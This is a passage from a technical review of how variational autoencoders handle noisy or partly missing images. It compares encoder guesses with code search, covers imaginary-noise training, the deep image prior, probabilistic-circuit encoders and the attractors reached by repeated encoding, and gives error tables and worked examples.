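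The paper compares the encoder's guess, a search that doesn't use the guess, and a search that starts from it. The errors below are mean squared, on the paper's scale, for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and medical scans (fastMRI).

| Method | Photographs: error | Time | Scans: error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 18.27 | 0.051 s | 161.2 | 0.081 s |
| Search only, 25 steps | 20.54 | 0.103 s | 152.1 | 0.142 s |
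| Search only, 50 steps | 18.01 | 0.193 s | 150.5 | 0.266 s |
| Encoder, then 25 steps | 17.86 | 0.156 s | 148.2 | 0.192 s |
| Encoder, then 50 steps | 17.84 | 0.241 s | 145.0 | 0.293 s |

Taking 50 search steps after the encoder's guess reduced the error by 2% on photographs and 10% on scans, using about five and four times the encoder's computation, respectively. This error measures how accurately the VAE reproduced clean images, so a model that copied its input perfectly would score best. For noise removal, Penninga and van Sloun show only example pictures, with added noise as strong as the scan itself. They judged the search clearly better than the encoder alone, but did not measure the error.

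Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, remove the encoder and search for each image's code instead. The codes are whole numbers drawn at random around a set of averages. Each step of the search decodes the current code, compares the result with the image, and changes the averages according to the remaining error and the distance from the prior. Their model used 25 times fewer parameters than VAEs with encoders and reconstructed images better.

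On images unlike the training data, it also did better than models that combine an encoder with a search. Penninga and van Sloun found that a search works best when it starts from the encoder's guess, but they tested on familiar kinds of images. The encoder's guess is probably less useful when an image is less like the training data. Vafaii and colleagues compared the models on unfamiliar images in general, so their results don't show how much noise the search removes.

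### Noise assumed inside the model

The search needs a value for the noise variance v, and a VAE can be trained with the same value. Saremi (2020), in *Learning and Inference in Imaginary Noise Models*, trained VAEs on clean digits with a loss that assumes strong noise in every pixel. The noise is imaginary because the encoder never receives a noisy image. This amounts to fixing the decoder variance v at a high value instead of learning it. Saremi proves that changing the assumed noise has the same effect as changing the weight of the KL term.

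In the worked example with faint texture, a linear VAE that learns v from clean images has an error of 5.6 on noisy ones. Fixing v at 0.12 lowers the error to about 1.6, close to the best possible 1.5. The VAE no longer reproduces the texture, so it also drops the noise that resembles it. Fixing v helps less if the clean images have no texture, and the error is still 2.0 with random encoder weights for the 90 empty directions.

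In the experiments with digits, the assumed noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.9, where black is 0 and white is 1. Saremi added real noise of the same strength to test digits. A standard VAE with the same architecture failed on them, while the VAE that assumed noise of 0.9 still produced recognisable digits. It also handled heavy salt-and-pepper noise, which its loss did not model.

The price was detail. The average KL term, converted to bits, limits how much the code can reveal about the image.

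| Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Limit on information in the code | Squared error on clean digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 bits | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 30 bits | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 12 bits | 20.7 |

Twelve bits can specify which of the ten digits an image shows and a little about its style. When Saremi gave the model 50 noisy copies of the same handwritten 3, its outputs varied in style. Saremi regards this variety as a sign of understanding, but for restoration it is an error, because all 50 copies came from one image.

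The results for noisy digits are pictures, without measured errors. In the one numerical comparison, which used the outputs to build classifiers that tolerate disturbances, a network trained on noisy digits with clean targets beat the VAE by more than 35%. A follow-up paper, *Unnormalized Variational Bayes* (2020), also concludes that models with imaginary noise cannot yet compete with explicit denoising. Assuming noise in the loss is therefore an easy precaution when training on noisy inputs is impossible. It suits independent noise on images with little fine detail, but is less suited to large black blocks, which are simple enough for even a short code to describe.

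### Holes at known positions

When the mask is known, both the deep image prior and the code search can compute the error on visible pixels only, so the black or grey filler has no influence on the output. The network or the prior fills in the missing pixels.

Ulyanov and colleagues tested the deep image prior on 11 standard images with half the pixels missing at random. It beat an older method based on convolutional sparse coding on all 11, by 0.3 to 6.5 dB. It also removed text printed over a photograph almost perfectly. It fills large holes by continuing textures from the visible part of the image, and the result depends on the learning rate. Ulyanov and colleagues do not expect it to work when filling the hole requires knowledge of what is missing, such as part of a face, because the network has not been trained on other faces. Deeper networks filled holes better, but direct connections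 between early and late layers made the results much worse.

A decoder trained on faces provides such knowledge, but the visible pixels still have to determine the code. Suppose 90% of one pattern's squared length in the worked example lies inside the hole, and the visible pixels have noise of variance 0.12. If the amounts of the other patterns are known, the best estimate recovers only 45% of this pattern on average, and its error is 0.55, compared with 0.11 for a complete noisy image. The prior supplies the rest, which moves the output towards the average image. The search also becomes slower, because changing the amount of this pattern hardly changes the visible pixels.

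### Summing over missing pixels

The probabilistic circuit that Braun and colleagues use as an encoder handles missing pixels exactly, in a single pass. A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution as a network of sums and products. Its inputs are simple distributions over single variables. Product units multiply the probabilities of separate groups of variables, and sum units take weighted averages of alternative distributions over the same group. The circuit can therefore sum over all possible values of a missing pixel by replacing that pixel's input with 1.

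A circuit for two pixels shows the difference between leaving a pixel out and setting it to zero. Suppose half of all images are bright, with each pixel white with probability 0.9, and half are dark, with each pixel white with probability 0.1. One pixel is white and the other is missing. Leaving it out gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

as the probability that the image is bright. If someone fills the gap with black, the circuit counts it as a measurement. The bright and dark alternatives then both have a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, and the answer drops to 0.5.

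Braun and colleagues' circuit models the pixels and the code jointly. To encode an incomplete image, it samples a code from the distribution given the visible pixels, and an ordinary neural decoder turns the code into a complete image. The training loss is the sum of three terms: the reconstruction error, a KL term that pulls the codes towards the prior, and a term that falls as the circuit gives higher joint probability to the training images and their codes.

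In the tests with randomly missing pixels, this model had a lower error than both the standard VAE and MIWAE on every set of images, although it had trained only on complete images. It also kept images recognisable when a central square or vertical bands were missing, and it had the lowest error on 18 of 20 sets of binary tables.

To find out which parts of the model matter, they removed one at a time.

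| Version | MNIST, complete | MNIST, pixels missing | CIFAR, complete | CIFAR, pixels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.13 | 5.06 | 16.29 | 20.64 |
| Without the joint-likelihood term | 7.45 | 19.87 | 35.70 | 67.52 |
| Without the KL term | 8.18 | 8.43 | 25.45 | 22.52 |

The joint-likelihood term matters most when pixels are missing. Without it, the circuit still sums exactly, but training no longer fits its distribution to the images, and the error with missing pixels nearly quadruples on MNIST and more than triples on CIFAR. Using the circuit as the decoder also raised this error, to 17.12 on MNIST and 68.31 on CIFAR.

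A circuit can also learn from an existing VAE when the original training images are no longer available. The circuit draws a code, the VAE's decoder turns it into an image, and the circuit trains on the result. In Braun and colleagues' tests, the new model roughly matched the VAE on complete images and, for most datasets, had lower error on incomplete ones.

Summing over missing values requires knowing which pixels are missing, so an unmarked black block remains part of the input. It also gives no comparable protection against noise in the visible pixels, which the circuit treats as measurements.

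### Repeated encoding and decoding

The output of an autoencoder can go through the network again, as in the associative memories of the 1980s. This removes more noise if each pass preserves the picture and weakens everything else. For example, if a linear network reproduces the ten patterns exactly and scales every other direction by 0.9, its error relative to the clean image falls from 9.9 after one pass to 2.5 after ten. But the best linear denoiser shrinks the patterns by 11% on every pass, so its error rises from 1.07 after one pass to 4.7 after ten.

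Repeatedly feeding a nonlinear network's output back into it can lead to any of several end points, called attractors. The denoiser for a single pixel that is 0 or 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.12, has two, at about 0.02 and 0.98. A reading of 0.45 becomes 0.40 after one pass and then drifts to 0.02 with more passes. The output looks cleaner because it is now close to one of the two possible originals, but the clean value is 1 with probability 0.40, so the expected squared error has risen from 0.24 after the first pass to 0.38.

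Whether that is cleaning or memorisation depends on what the attractors are. A damaged image can end up near its own original if the attractors cover the range of possible images, but if they are individual training images, the network replaces the input with one of them. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on small photographs, digits and pictures of clothing, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They encoded and decoded training images repeatedly until the codes stopped changing, then compared each end point with the most similar training image.

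With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, many end points closely matched training images, and the error on test images was high. With larger codes, the end points were less like any one training image and the test error was lower. A small code limits noise in a single pass through the autoencoder, but over many passes it can lead the autoencoder to output memorised training images. Training time had a similar effect. A network with a code of 128 numbers at first sent every input to the same attractor, then memorised training images early in training and generalised later.

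As training went on, the attractors reached from pure noise became more like those reached from real images, so a clean-looking result is no evidence that the input contained a picture. The path to the attractor is more informative. Fumero and colleagues used a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet and measured how far an image's codes were from the training images' attractors along that path. On four test sets, this score was higher for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one 91% to 93% of the time. When codes were compared directly with those of training images, the figure was between 32% and 89%.

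An ordinary VAE may have no useful attractor near an image. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, drawing a random code each time, and the image drifted from the original. The encoder was trained only on real images, so it had no training in mapping the decoder's outputs back to the codes that produced them.

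One remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises the distance between a code and the code the encoder gives its decoded image. The same method can correct a VAE that has already been trained, using only images its decoder generates. In tests, a digit classifier worked from the codes while an attacker changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was 5.8% for the ordinary VAE, 88.1% for one trained with the new term from the start, and 72.8% for one corrected afterwards. Training with the term from the start took 1.5 times as long as training the ordinary VAE and barely changed the reconstruction error. The experiments covered only deliberate attacks, so the effect on random noise and masks has not been measured.
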